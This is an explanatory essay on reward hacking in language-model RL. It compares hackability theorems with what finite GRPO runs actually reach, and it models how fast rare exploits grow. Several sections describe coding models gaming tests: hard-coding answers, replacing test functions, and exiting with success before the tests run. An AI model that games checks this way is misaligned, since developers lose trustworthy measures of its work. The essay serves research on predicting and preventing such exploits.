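# Which reward exploits training actually finds: theorems about optimal policies and the limits of finite gradient-based training

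## What the theorems claim and what a training run does

Reward hacking occurs when a machine learning system earns a high score without doing the task the score is meant to measure. In a well-known early case, a boat in a racing video game went in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track. Language models now show the same failure in programming tasks, where a model can get its code to pass the tests by tampering with them. Developers have described such behaviour in the reports they publish with recent frontier models, according to *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026).

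Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking and proved that almost any imperfect score leaves room for it. Their theorem concerns what is possible, but a developer training a particular model for a few hundred steps needs to know whether that run will find an exploit, which depends on factors the theorem leaves out.

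### Policies, rewards and exploits

A policy is the rule by which a model chooses its outputs. A language model's policy gives every possible response y to a prompt x a probability π(y | x), so the same prompt can produce different responses. The policy's expected reward, J(π), is the average reward its responses receive across prompts. A policy is optimal for a given reward if no other policy has a higher expected reward.

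The true reward is a score for what the designers want. They usually cannot compute it during training, so they train on a proxy reward that they can compute, such as a test suite, a reward model (a second model trained to predict human ratings) or an AI judge. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes passing unit tests as a proxy for working code. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes a similar proxy for repairing real software. The model gets a description of a fault and a copy of the project from before the fault was repaired. The designers want a correct repair, but the reward depends on whether the model's code passes hidden tests, which fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code.

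An exploit is a response, or a kind of response, that earns proxy reward while failing the intended task. For example, in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on an arithmetic puzzle. The model had to return two pieces of code, one that solves the puzzle and one that tests the solution, and it got full reward whenever the solution passed the test. It could therefore earn full reward without solving the puzzle by writing a test that always passes. The researchers checked which solutions were correct with a separate test, which they used only for evaluation and never in training.

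Reward hacking, as used here, occurs over the course of training, when proxy reward rises through exploits while true reward stagnates or falls. A single exploit in one response is not enough to count as reward hacking.

### How a model comes to the reward stage

Language models usually go through reinforcement learning last, after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. The resulting policy gives some probability to whatever is common in those documents, including sloppy shortcuts in code. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate examples of good responses. Reinforcement learning doesn't need example responses. The model writes its own, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

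*DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes the whole training sequence for one mathematics model. The developers fine-tuned a pretrained base model on 776,000 worked examples, then applied reinforcement learning on about 144,000 questions. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

The starting model, which is the model just before reinforcement learning, strongly affects which exploits training finds. This kind of reinforcement learning begins its search through possible programs with a policy that already writes some things often and others hardly ever.

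### One step of policy-gradient training

Most reinforcement learning for language models uses a policy gradient. At each step, the training program samples several responses, called rollouts, from the current model for each prompt in a batch. The grader scores every rollout, and the program subtracts an average score from each rollout's score to get its advantage. The program then adjusts the model's parameters to make rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The next step samples from the updated model.

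The common variant called GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, takes its average from the group of rollouts that answer the same prompt. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

the reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. An earlier method, PPO, needed a second large model to estimate the average, and GRPO saves that expense.

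In a group of eight rollouts where one earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the success gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each failure about −0.38. If seven of the eight succeed, each success gets only about 0.38. The same reward therefore produces seven times the advantage when only one rollout succeeds, whether that success came from honest work or an exploit. If all eight rollouts score the same, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing, however many of its answers were wrong, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) also points out.

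In its simplest form, the update moves the parameters along the sum of A_i ∇ log π(y_i | x) over the sampled rollouts, where ∇ log π(y_i | x) is the direction in parameter space that makes response y_i more probable. Practical versions use clipping to limit how far one batch can change the probability of a response. Many recipes (full sets of training choices) also penalize the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained policy's distribution has moved from the starting model's.

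A response that was not sampled has no term in that sum, so its reward does not affect the update, even though it may be higher than any reward in the batch. The response's probability can still change, because all responses share the same parameters, and making one response more likely also makes similar ones more likely. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) built a simulator of reward hacking and found it necessary to model this effect, so an outcome on one problem in the simulator changes the model's behaviour on other problems. Training therefore gets its evidence only from sampled responses, but the behaviours it changes are only roughly limited to the ones it sampled.

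### Existence and arrival

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a true reward hackable when a stated set of policies contains a pair where one policy scores higher on the proxy and the other scores higher on the true reward. They deliberately "make no assumptions about the path through policy space that optimisation takes". Reinforcement learning often settles on policies that are not optimal, and better optimisation sometimes changes behaviour suddenly. In one case they cite, a simulated running animal started doing cartwheels, and its performance exceeded earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator. A guarantee that held for every path would therefore be useful, but their theorem shows that such a guarantee is almost never available.

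Other results concern the optimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed in 2020, in a result discussed by Skalse and colleagues, that if a proxy leaves out some of the features that matter, optimising it can drive the true reward arbitrarily low, under certain assumptions about costs and diminishing returns. This conclusion is stronger because it concerns the policy at the end of successful optimisation rather than some pair of policies. However, the result does not give the number of steps needed to reach that policy.

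A run of 300 updates visits 301 policies, counting the starting model, and each is close to the one before. A theorem about all policies, or about the best one, can be true even if the run visits none of the reward-hacking policies it applies to. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and they suggest that later work should weigh hackability by the probability that optimisation will reach the policies in question.

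An experiment by Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, shows how wide the gap can be. They trained a small model on mathematics problems with AI judges as the only source of reward. One judge accepted a stock string containing no mathematical work as a correct answer on 90% of the problems they checked. The base model was right on about 17% of their hard problems, so always writing the string would have earned far more reward than trying to solve them. Yet in three 300-step runs with that judge on the hard problems, no exploit took hold, which they defined as a rise of five percentage points in an exploit's share of test responses, sustained over two checks. In another run, against a different judge with known weaknesses, only 5 of 76,800 responses used any of the fourteen kinds of exploit they tracked, and again none took hold. When they planted the same strings in the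 starting model by fine-tuning, the model learned to exploit the judges in several runs.

The first half of that experiment offers little reassurance, because the model was small and a mathematics model is unlikely to write meaningless stock strings. Many coding models, by contrast, already hard-code answers to tests or interfere with the tests themselves, as Rogero documents. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes both situations. In some of its environments, models found an exploit by chance, were rewarded for it and used it more. In others, cheating earned reward from the beginning and became the dominant approach.

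The starting model doesn't determine the outcome by itself, either. Deng and colleagues recorded 325 runs on programming problems and found that training from the same starting model could go very differently when they changed the order of the problems, the number of rollouts or the learning rate. Even repeated runs of one recipe differed in when cheating came to dominate, because each run learns from its own random sample of responses. The relevant policies are therefore the reachable ones, which a given run has a real chance of arriving at from its starting model within its budget, and some policies are more reachable than others.

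### A run with three exploits

In a made-up example, a developer trains a coding model on hard problems. The proxy reward is 1 if the test suite reports success and 0 if not. The run lasts 300 steps and draws 8 rollouts for each of 32 problems per step, for a total of 256 rollouts per step and 76,800 overall. This is the size of the runs by Lyu and colleagues, but the exploit rates below are invented.

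| Exploit | What the response does | How often the starting model writes it | How often it earns reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hard-codes the answers to the visible tests | 1 in 100 | 30% |
| B | Replaces the test function | 1 in 1,000 | 90% |
| C | Ends the program with a success code before the tests run | 1 in 1,000,000 | always |

The exploits are real. Exploit A hard-codes outputs for known test inputs, which *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, lists among its standard patterns. It fails 70% of the time in the example because the suite also contains tests that the model cannot see. Exploit B is the trick from the arithmetic puzzle. For exploit C, *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) gives a one-line Python version. A command at the top of the submission kills the process with exit code 0, which normally signals success,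 before any check has run.

Suppose there is a problem that the model cannot solve. A correct program would earn a reward of 1, but the model never writes one, and its honest attempts earn 0. Among the remaining policies, always hard-coding has an expected reward of 0.3, always replacing the test function has 0.9, and always ending the program early has 1. Ending the program early is therefore optimal, although its true reward is 0. Someone reasoning from the optimal policy would conclude that this is the exploit to worry about.

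The order is reversed when the exploits are ranked by how much they contribute to the starting model's expected reward. That reward on such a problem is 0.01 × 0.3 + 0.001 × 0.9 + 0.000001 × 1, or about 0.0039. Exploit A contributes about three quarters of it, B nearly all the rest, and C about one part in 3,900. If C's rate stayed at one in a million, it would appear on average 0.08 times per run, and most runs of this size would never sample it. The rate may change during training, however. Training on A or B could make the model more likely to tamper with tests in general, including through C, or it could make B so common in the rollouts that C never appears. The fact that C is optimal therefore doesn't determine whether training ever finds it.

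A researcher who wants to predict which exploits a real run will find can first check which policies the theorem covers and whether the run could produce any of them. The researcher then computes how many training steps an exploit would need to grow from its starting rate, measures that rate on the actual starting model, and measures how often the run's grader rewards the exploit. The product of the two measurements, called exposure, indicates how quickly rewarded examples will accumulate. These numbers guide the choice of data and training settings. During the run, the researcher watches for exploits that grow, including ones nobody listed beforehand. If the run ends without any, the researcher judges whether the exploits were out of reach or the run only stopped too soon.

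## Reading a hackability theorem: which policies it covers

Skalse and colleagues define hackability relative to a set of policies. The same pair of proxy and true rewards can be hackable over one set and unhackable over another, so anyone applying their theorem to a training run first has to identify the relevant set of policies.

In full, the definition is this. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are hackable, relative to a policy set Π and an environment, if Π contains policies π and π′ such that

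J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected rewards under R₁ and R₂. If Π contains no such pair, the two rewards are unhackable. Both inequalities are strict, so a policy that gains on one reward and ties on the other doesn't count. It also makes no difference which of the two rewards is the proxy.

An unhackable pair of reward functions is of little interest if either is trivial on Π (every policy in Π earns the same under it) or if the two are equivalent on Π (they rank all policies in Π in the same order). Skalse and colleagues asked whether any other unhackable pairs exist.

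The first example is a robot that can clean any combination of a house's attic, bedroom and kitchen, which makes eight policies. Suppose the owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen. This pair is unhackable. To score higher on the proxy, the robot must clean at least one more of the two rewarded rooms. That adds at least 1 to the true reward, and skipping the kitchen subtracts at most 1, so the true reward can't fall. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms (1 against 0) but lower on the true reward (1 against 2).

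A proxy can also ignore differences in value and still be unhackable, as when the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 and the proxy gives 1 for each. Raising the kitchen's value from 2 to 3 makes the pair hackable, because the attic and bedroom together score higher than the kitchen on the proxy (2 against 1) but are now worth less (2.5 against 3).

If the robot can instead clean each room with some probability, the proxy that left out only the kitchen becomes hackable, even though the rewards are the same. A robot that always cleans only the attic scores 1 on both rewards. A robot that cleans the attic nine times in ten and always cleans the kitchen scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward. A language model samples its responses at random, so it resembles a robot that cleans each room with some probability.

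### Why random policies make nearly every pair hackable

The general result concerns agents that act step by step. At each step the agent is in some state s and takes some action a. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far and the action is the next token, or piece of text. The visit count of a policy,

F^π(s, a) = E[Σ_t γ^t · 1(s_t = s, a_t = a)],

is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later steps discounted by a factor γ. The policy's expected reward is then

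J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F^π(s, a),

summed over all states and actions. This works like a shopping bill, with the visit counts as quantities and the reward function as the list of prices. The bill is linear in the quantities, and the proof rests on that fact.

We can treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. For each non-trivial reward function, expected reward rises fastest in one direction, and policies with equal expected reward lie on a flat surface at right angles to it. If two reward functions have different directions, then from any point with room to move in every direction, some move raises one expected reward and lowers the other. The policies at the start and end of that move are the pair the definition requires. Such a move is impossible only if the two directions are the same, in which case the two reward functions rank all policies identically.

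The exact version, Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues, applies to any policy set that contains an open set, meaning a region that includes all the close neighbours of each policy in it. Any two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable on such a policy set are equivalent on it. The set of all random policies contains such a region. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues, 2026) proves the same theorem by comparing the gradients of the two expected rewards at each policy, as part of a wider theory that also covers errors in an agent's model of its environment.

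Such pairs arise easily in the coding example from the previous section. Exploit B replaces the test function and passes 90% of the time. If the starting model solves a problem honestly 5% of the time, a second policy could solve it honestly 4% of the time and use exploit B five percentage points more often, with correspondingly fewer failed attempts. Its proxy reward would be 0.035 higher and its true reward 0.01 lower. Changes a thousand times smaller would still raise proxy reward and lower true reward, so a hackable pair exists very close to the starting model.

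Theorem 1 guarantees that a bad direction exists, but it gives no reason to think that the next training update will take it. A policy-gradient step goes roughly in the direction where proxy reward rises fastest. If this direction is less than a right angle from the one where true reward rises fastest, a small enough step raises both. For example, an update that turns failed attempts into correct programs raises both.

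Theorem 1 still applies if we exclude policies that do badly on the proxy, on the grounds that a good learning algorithm would not end up with them. Skalse and colleagues call a policy ε-suboptimal if its expected reward is within ε of the best possible. They show that the theorem applies to the set of all such policies for any ε above zero, because the set has volume however small ε is. It also applies to policies that are nearly deterministic.

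The argument fails at ε = 0. Policies that are exactly optimal for the proxy all earn the same proxy reward, so no two of them can satisfy the definition. The theorem covers every policy set with volume but does not apply to the set of exactly optimal policies, so "optimal-policy theorem" is a loose label for it.

### Finite sets and the policies a network can produce

The opposite is true for finite sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that for any reward function and any finite set of policies, some other non-trivial reward is unhackable with respect to the first but not equivalent to it. The proof gradually changes the first reward into its negative, which reverses the ranking of the policies. Along the way, some strict preference must become a tie before any preference has reversed. The reward at that point satisfies the theorem.

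Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that the theorem needs one more condition, that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on a single line. With only two policies, for example, a reward that ties them is trivial, so any two non-trivial rewards rank them either in the same order or in opposite orders. They regard the omission as minor, and the condition is easy to meet.

The finite result shows only that some suitable proxy exists. The proxy a developer has written may still be hackable, as the attic-only proxy was for the robot's eight policies.

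The 301 policies that a 300-step training run visits are a finite set, so Theorem 1 doesn't apply to them. A developer could check after the run whether the proxy misranks any two of them, by measuring both rewards on saved copies of the model, but nobody knows beforehand which policies the run will visit.

A developer might instead consider every policy that the network could produce under some setting of its weights. That set is infinite, but for a language model it has no volume in the theorem's sense. Possible texts vastly outnumber weights, so changing the weights can't adjust every text's probability independently. Skalse and colleagues only partly settle whether such sets allow non-trivial unhackable pairs: they give one infinite set without volume that does and another where the same approach fails. This gap matters little in practice. By ordinary calculus, if both expected rewards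 have non-zero gradients at some setting of the weights and the gradients point in different directions, a small change to the weights raises one reward and lowers the other. An imperfect proxy will almost always meet this condition, so it will be hackable over the network's policies too.

### What the definition assumes about training

Skalse and colleagues use "optimising" a proxy to mean running a search that tends to move toward policies with higher proxy reward, whether or not it reaches an optimum. They assume nothing about the path the search takes. They call this choice conservative but defend it by arguing that researchers don't understand optimisation in deep reinforcement learning well. They leave to later work the question of when a hackable proxy is safe in a probabilistic or approximate sense, "or when subject to only limited optimization".

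They also see a weakness in the definition's symmetry. A policy with low proxy reward and very high true reward is enough to make a pair hackable, even if no training run would find it. An agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that its proxy reward for doing so would be too low.

In their discussion, however, they write that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". The claim about hackability follows from the theorem, but the conclusion about safety also requires the premise that optimisation is likely enough to reach a bad policy, which they chose not to assume. Their practical advice, to validate a policy trained on a learned reward before deploying it, holds without that premise.

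In the coding example, one policy always uses exploit C, which ends the program with a success code before the tests run. It earns 1 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward. Another policy solves 5% of problems honestly and fails the rest, so it earns 0.05 on both. The proxy and the true reward rank these policies in opposite orders, which makes the pair of rewards hackable. This proof doesn't use the rate at which the starting model writes C, so it can't help predict whether a training run will produce the policy that always uses C.

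### Theorems about the end of optimisation

Other theorems do concern an optimum or a limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world by a list of attributes that a person cares about and always wants more of. Limited resources force trade-offs among these attributes. An AI system receives a proxy that depends on only some of them, and it changes the world step by step to raise that proxy. Their theorems cover states of the world instead of policies, in particular the states at the end of this process, which they assume raises the proxy as high as possible.

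Their first result is that if the process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum. Otherwise the system could give up a little more of a missing attribute and spend the freed resources on one that the proxy rewards. Their main result, the unlimited loss of true utility described earlier, requires two conditions. The feasible states above any given level of utility must form a compact set, which loosely means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or worse than that level. At least one missing attribute must also be able to fall far enough.

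They illustrate the model with a recommendation system that has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. The highest possible total is 20, with 5 of each. Suppose the system starts with 2 each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16, and the proxy is revenue plus engagement. If no attribute can fall below zero, the proxy's optimum has about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and no diversity or well-being, for a total of 14.1, which is worse than the start. But the system can pass through 5 of each on the way, and stopping there would give the highest possible true utility.

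Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that the decline happens "regardless of the optimization algorithm", which is true of any algorithm that satisfies their assumption of complete optimisation. They also prove that small gains in the proxy near the starting state increase true utility, if the proxy contains the attributes that matter most at that state and the system doesn't waste resources.

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth finds the main theorem's conditions both too weak and too strong. They are too weak because whether optimisation causes a loss depends on how far the attributes missing from the proxy can fall. In one of Neth's examples, the value of a state is x + y, the feasible states satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 with neither attribute below zero, and the proxy is x alone. Optimisation ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0, for a total of about 4.25. That is a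 loss for someone who started at (3, 3) with a total of 6, but a small gain for someone who started at (2, 2) with a total of 4. The conditions are too strong because they exclude any true utility that has a lower limit. The true reward in the coding example can't go below 0, so a guarantee of arbitrarily low reward doesn't apply there.

Neth proposes a different condition, that some attribute missing from the proxy starts above its minimum and that every state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the start. Complete optimisation then leaves utility below its starting level, even when utility has a lower limit. This better explains why proxies fail, but it still describes only the long run, and Neth states that it gives no rate of convergence. Neth's preferred remedy is to stop optimising once utility falls, provided someone can detect the fall. This is close to the early stopping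 that Karwowski and colleagues suggest for reinforcement learning.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, call a proxy catastrophic if every optimiser drives expected human value to its lowest possible level as the optimiser's power grows without limit. They show that in a world with finitely many states, none of which humans regard as perfect, allowing the proxy to disagree with human values on a single state is enough for a catastrophic proxy to exist. Their example is a railway junction with four settings, which humans value at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for a crash, 0. The proxy matches the first three values but gives the crash a value of 1.

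The theorem establishes that some proxy with one error is catastrophic, but most such proxies could still be harmless. It also places the catastrophe in the limit of increasing optimisation power. One optimiser in the paper multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(k × proxy value) and rescales, where k is the optimiser's power. Suppose the crash starts at one in a million and the other three settings are equally likely. At k = 10, expected human value has risen from 0.67 to 0.87, and the probability of a crash is still only about 7 in a million. The crash becomes as likely as the best setting only at k ≈ 127. Although k does not count training steps, the example shows that a proxy that is catastrophic in the limit can be beneficial over a wide range of lower k.

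A theorem can also assume optimisation as an axiom. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove that any optimised agent will put too little effort into qualities that its evaluation doesn't cover, whatever the training method. "Effective optimization" is one of their five axioms, so anyone applying the result to a particular model must first show that its training was effective in the sense the axiom requires.

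### Comparison with a reference policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines hacking relative to a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. It argues that the earlier definition is too strict, since a proxy would have to match the true reward up to scaling to count as unhackable. That objection is roughly right for policy sets with volume, but it leaves out finite ones.

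Under their own definition, a proxy is reasonable if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for a reasonable proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The proxy is hackable if at least one of its optimal policies does this. In one of their examples, a traffic simulator, the proxy is average speed and the true objective is to minimise total commuting time. Trained cars learned to block the on-ramps, which let the highway traffic move quickly while the cars on the ramps stood still.

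Whether a proxy counts as flawed depends on the baseline its optimal policy is compared with. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) call a proxy misspecified if its optimal policy falls short of the best achievable true reward. A proxy whose optimal policy improves on the base policy but still falls short of that maximum is misspecified under their definition but not hackable under Laidlaw and colleagues'.

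The definition of a hackable proxy refers to an optimal policy, but Laidlaw and colleagues tested it on trained ones. They trained policies on the proxy in five environments, with five random seeds each, without penalizing deviation from the base policy. True reward ended below the base policy's in all five environments. In the language-model environment, median true reward fell from 16.4 to 9.2. These results are evidence about training in those environments, whether or not any of the policies was optimal.

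In the coding example, suppose the base policy is a starting model that solves a problem 5% of the time and uses the three exploits at the rates given earlier. Its responses pass the tests about 5.4% of the time, and passing correlates with being correct at about 0.96. The test suite is an excellent proxy by this measure, but it is also hackable in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense, because always using C is optimal for the proxy and has a true reward of 0. Always writing a correct program is optimal too, but the definition requires only that some optimal policy do worse than the base policy. The correlation is high because the base policy hardly ever uses exploits, so it may not stay high if training makes them more common.

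Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a bound that doesn't mention optimality at all. For any policy that does only things the base policy sometimes does,

Δ_true / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × (Δ_proxy / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) χ²)).

Here Δ is the policy's gain over the base policy in each reward, σ is the reward's standard deviation under the base policy, and r is the correlation. The χ² divergence measures how far the policy's behaviour has moved from the base policy's, and it grows very fast when the policy often does what the base policy almost never does.

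Suppose training doubles the honest success rate to 10% and the probability of every other response shrinks in proportion. Then χ² is about 0.05, proxy reward rises by 5 percentage points, and the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 3.6 points, compared with an actual gain of 5. For a policy that always uses C, χ² is about a million and the bound is far below any possible reward, so it guarantees nothing. Using the bound also requires estimating r by checking a sample of the starting model's responses against the true reward. But the bound applies to the policies that a training run passes through, long before any optimum.

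| Result | Policies or states covered | What follows for a trained model | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skalse and colleagues, Theorem 1 | Any policy set with volume, including all near-optimal policies | Some change of policy would raise the proxy and lower the true reward | That training makes that change |
| Skalse and colleagues, Theorem 2, as corrected | Any finite set whose visit counts are not all on one line | Some imperfect proxy never reverses the true ranking on that set | That the proxy in use is such a proxy |
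| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, main theorem | States at the end of complete optimisation | Optimising the proxy completely would do harm, if the conditions hold | When the harm begins, or whether this run gets that far |
| Cross and colleagues | The limit of unlimited optimising power | A proxy with a single error can be catastrophic in the limit | That this proxy is, or that a finite run comes close |
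| Laidlaw and colleagues, definition | Policies optimal for the proxy | If the proxy is hackable, a perfect optimiser could end below the base policy | What a run that stops earlier will do |
| Laidlaw and colleagues, bound | Every policy that stays within what the base policy sometimes does | A minimum for true reward, given r, χ² and the proxy gain | Anything useful once the policy has moved far away |

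### The case for worst-case results

A forecast for one run depends on its starting model, number of rollouts and learning rate, and it may fail when a developer changes any of them. A program that exits before the tests run can earn full reward regardless of all three. That will still be true for a later model that writes such programs once in a hundred attempts, and for a later training method that searches far more thoroughly. If the developer changes the grader to check whether the tests ran, this version of exploit C no longer earns reward under any optimiser. A developer who relies on C being rare has to measure its rate again for each new model.

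Theorem 1 shows that developers cannot write an imperfect proxy and prove it safe against every possible change of policy. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers must restrict the set of policies, limit or otherwise control the optimisation, or avoid optimising a reward.

A worst-case verdict hardly distinguishes serious flaws from minor ones. A test suite that anyone can pass by exiting early is hackable, and so is one that gives slightly too much weight to speed. Skalse and colleagues suggest counting a pair of policies only if their true rewards differ by more than some threshold ε, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues develop a version for models of an environment, in which both differences must exceed ε. With a threshold of 0.1 on both rewards, always using C no longer forms a hackable pair with solving 5% of problems, since their true rewards differ by only 0.05, but it does form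 one with solving half of them. The threshold excludes negligible disagreements, but the verdict still depends on which policies are in the set.

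## Working out how long training needs to reach an exploit

The theorems so far don't show whether a run would need 300 steps or 300 million to find exploit C. For a simplified kind of policy, we can work out the number of steps with calculus. It depends mostly on how often the starting model already writes the exploit.

### Growth from a rare start

A softmax policy keeps a number for each response, called its logit, and gives the response a probability proportional to e raised to that number. Suppose there is one prompt, every response has a logit of its own, and training follows the exact gradient of expected reward instead of an estimate from samples. The logit θ(y) of response y then changes at the rate

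dθ(y)/dt = π(y) A(y), with A(y) = r(y) − V,

where V is the policy's current expected reward. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, obtain this equation as a special case of a more general one. Time t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates, for a small learning rate.

The factor A(y) is positive for responses with above-average reward, so training reinforces them. The factor π(y) appears because the gradient weights each response by how often the policy produces it. Training therefore barely reinforces an exploit that has a large advantage but a tiny probability.

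Now take two responses, an exploit with probability p and a failed attempt with probability 1 − p, and let the exploit's reward be higher by D. The exploit's advantage is (1 − p)D and the failed attempt's is −pD. Multiplied by the probabilities, these give equal and opposite rates: the exploit's logit rises at Dp(1 − p) and the other falls at Dp(1 − p). The gap between the two logits is the log of the odds p/(1 − p), so the log odds grow at 2Dp(1 − p). A small change in log odds changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, which gives

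dp/dt = 2D p²(1 − p)².

While p is small, this is about 2Dp². An exploit that is ten times rarer grows a hundred times more slowly in absolute terms. Integrating from a starting probability p₀ to one half gives the time

T = [1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) − 2 ln(p₀/(1 − p₀))] / (2D).

With D = 1, T is about 54 units for an exploit with a starting probability of 1 in 100, 506 for 1 in 1,000 and 500,000 for 1 in a million. The 1/p₀ term dominates for rare exploits, so T is roughly 1/(2Dp₀).

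Most of that time passes while the exploit is still rare. From 1 in 1,000, it takes 452 of the 506 units to reach 1 in 100, another 47 to reach 1 in 10, and fewer than 7 to go from there to one half. Someone watching only the average proxy reward would see almost no change for nine tenths of the time and then a jump.

In the coding example, failed attempts earn 0, so D is the rate at which the tests accept the exploit. When each exploit competes only with failed attempts, hard-coding (exploit A) takes about 180 units to reach one half, replacing the test function (B) about 560, and ending the program early (C) 500,000. The logit's early growth is proportional to exposure, defined earlier as the starting rate times the acceptance rate. A later section compares exposure with the onset that researchers have measured.

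The calculation treats all failed attempts as a single response. If they are many different texts, each with its own logit, none of those logits falls noticeably. Only the exploit's logit changes much, so T doubles.

### Dividing by the spread of rewards

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. If the group were infinitely large, that standard deviation would be D√(p(1 − p)), and the exploit's advantage would become √((1 − p)/p). This is about 1,000 for an exploit at 1 in a million. The reward gap D cancels, so a barely profitable exploit would grow as fast as a very profitable one. The time to reach one half becomes

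T = (1 − 2p₀)/√(p₀(1 − p₀)),

or about 10, 32 and 1,000 units for the same three starting rates. A thousandfold drop in the starting rate, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, now costs a factor of only 32.

Actual groups are much too small for this. If k of G rollouts earn 1 and the rest earn 0, each success has an advantage of √((G − k)/k). A lone success has the largest advantage, √(G − 1), which is the 2.65 computed earlier for a group of eight. *MaPP* (2026) calls the average advantage that a response with a given reward receives on a prompt with a given success rate its "intrinsic advantage". For a success on a prompt with a success rate of 1 in 1,000, that average is 2.64 in a group of eight, compared with 31.6 in an infinite group.

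With the advantage capped, T is again roughly inversely proportional to the exploit's initial probability, p₀. When p is far below 1/G, a group contains the exploit with probability about Gp. One appearance raises the exploit's logit by √(G − 1)/G times the learning rate and lowers the failed attempt's logit by the same amount. On average, the log odds therefore grow at about 2√(G − 1)p, and T is roughly 1/(2√(G − 1)p₀). Raising G from 8 to 64 makes a very rare exploit grow three times as fast per group, but each group requires eight times as many rollouts.

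| How the logits move | From 1 in 100 | From 1 in 1,000 | From 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient, D = 1 | 54 | 506 | 500,000 |
| Exact gradient, divided by the spread of an infinite group | 10 | 32 | 1,000 |
| GRPO in groups of 8, averaged over the possible groups | 22 | 193 | 189,000 |
| Each logit grows at its advantage alone, D = 1 | 4.6 | 6.9 | 13.8 |

The last row drops the factor π(y), which gives the replicator equation of evolutionary biology, where a type's share grows in proportion to that share and to its fitness above the average. The time to reach an exploit then depends only on the logarithm of its starting odds, so training would reach exploit C soon after B. Natural policy gradient behaves this way, but it requires inverting a matrix with as many rows as the model has parameters, which Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good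 Teacher?*, call impractical for large language models. Forecasting an exploit by extending a straight line in log odds assumes something close to the last row. Under the other rules, the predicted time for a rare exploit would be far too early.

The row for groups of eight gives an average, and a single run can be far from it. At 1 in a million, the exploit appears on average once in 125,000 groups, and until then training has no effect on it. The effect of its first appearance depends on the learning rate. At a rate of 1, one rewarded appearance roughly doubles the exploit's odds. At a rate of 10, one response that passes the tests by hard-coding, in a group with seven failures, raises hard-coding from 1% to 88% of responses. If replacing the test function had come up first instead, it would have risen from 0.1% to 37%. With large steps, a lucky early sample can therefore commit the policy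 to whichever exploit it contains before a better one has appeared.

### Competition between responses

An exploit spreads only if its reward is higher than the policy's current average. Shang and colleagues point out that a response with a proxy reward below the starting average generally doesn't gain probability, because exact-gradient training never lowers the average and the response's reward therefore stays below it. Suppose the coding model solves a problem honestly 40% of the time, and hard-coding passes the tests 30% of the time. Hard-coding then has a negative advantage, so training makes it rarer. On a problem that the model can't solve, the same exploit has a positive advantage and becomes more common.

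A rewarded honest solution can keep even an optimal exploit rare. Suppose the model solves a problem 5% of the time and writes exploit C once in a million attempts, and both get a reward of 1. They have the same advantage, but the honest solution's logit starts out growing 50,000 times as fast. As honest solutions become more common, average reward approaches 1 and C's advantage approaches zero. C can't end up as more than about 1 response in 50,000, although always writing C is still an optimal policy for the proxy. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* uses the phrase "rich-get-richer" for dynamics of this sort, in which the model's state before reinforcement learning influences what it learns.

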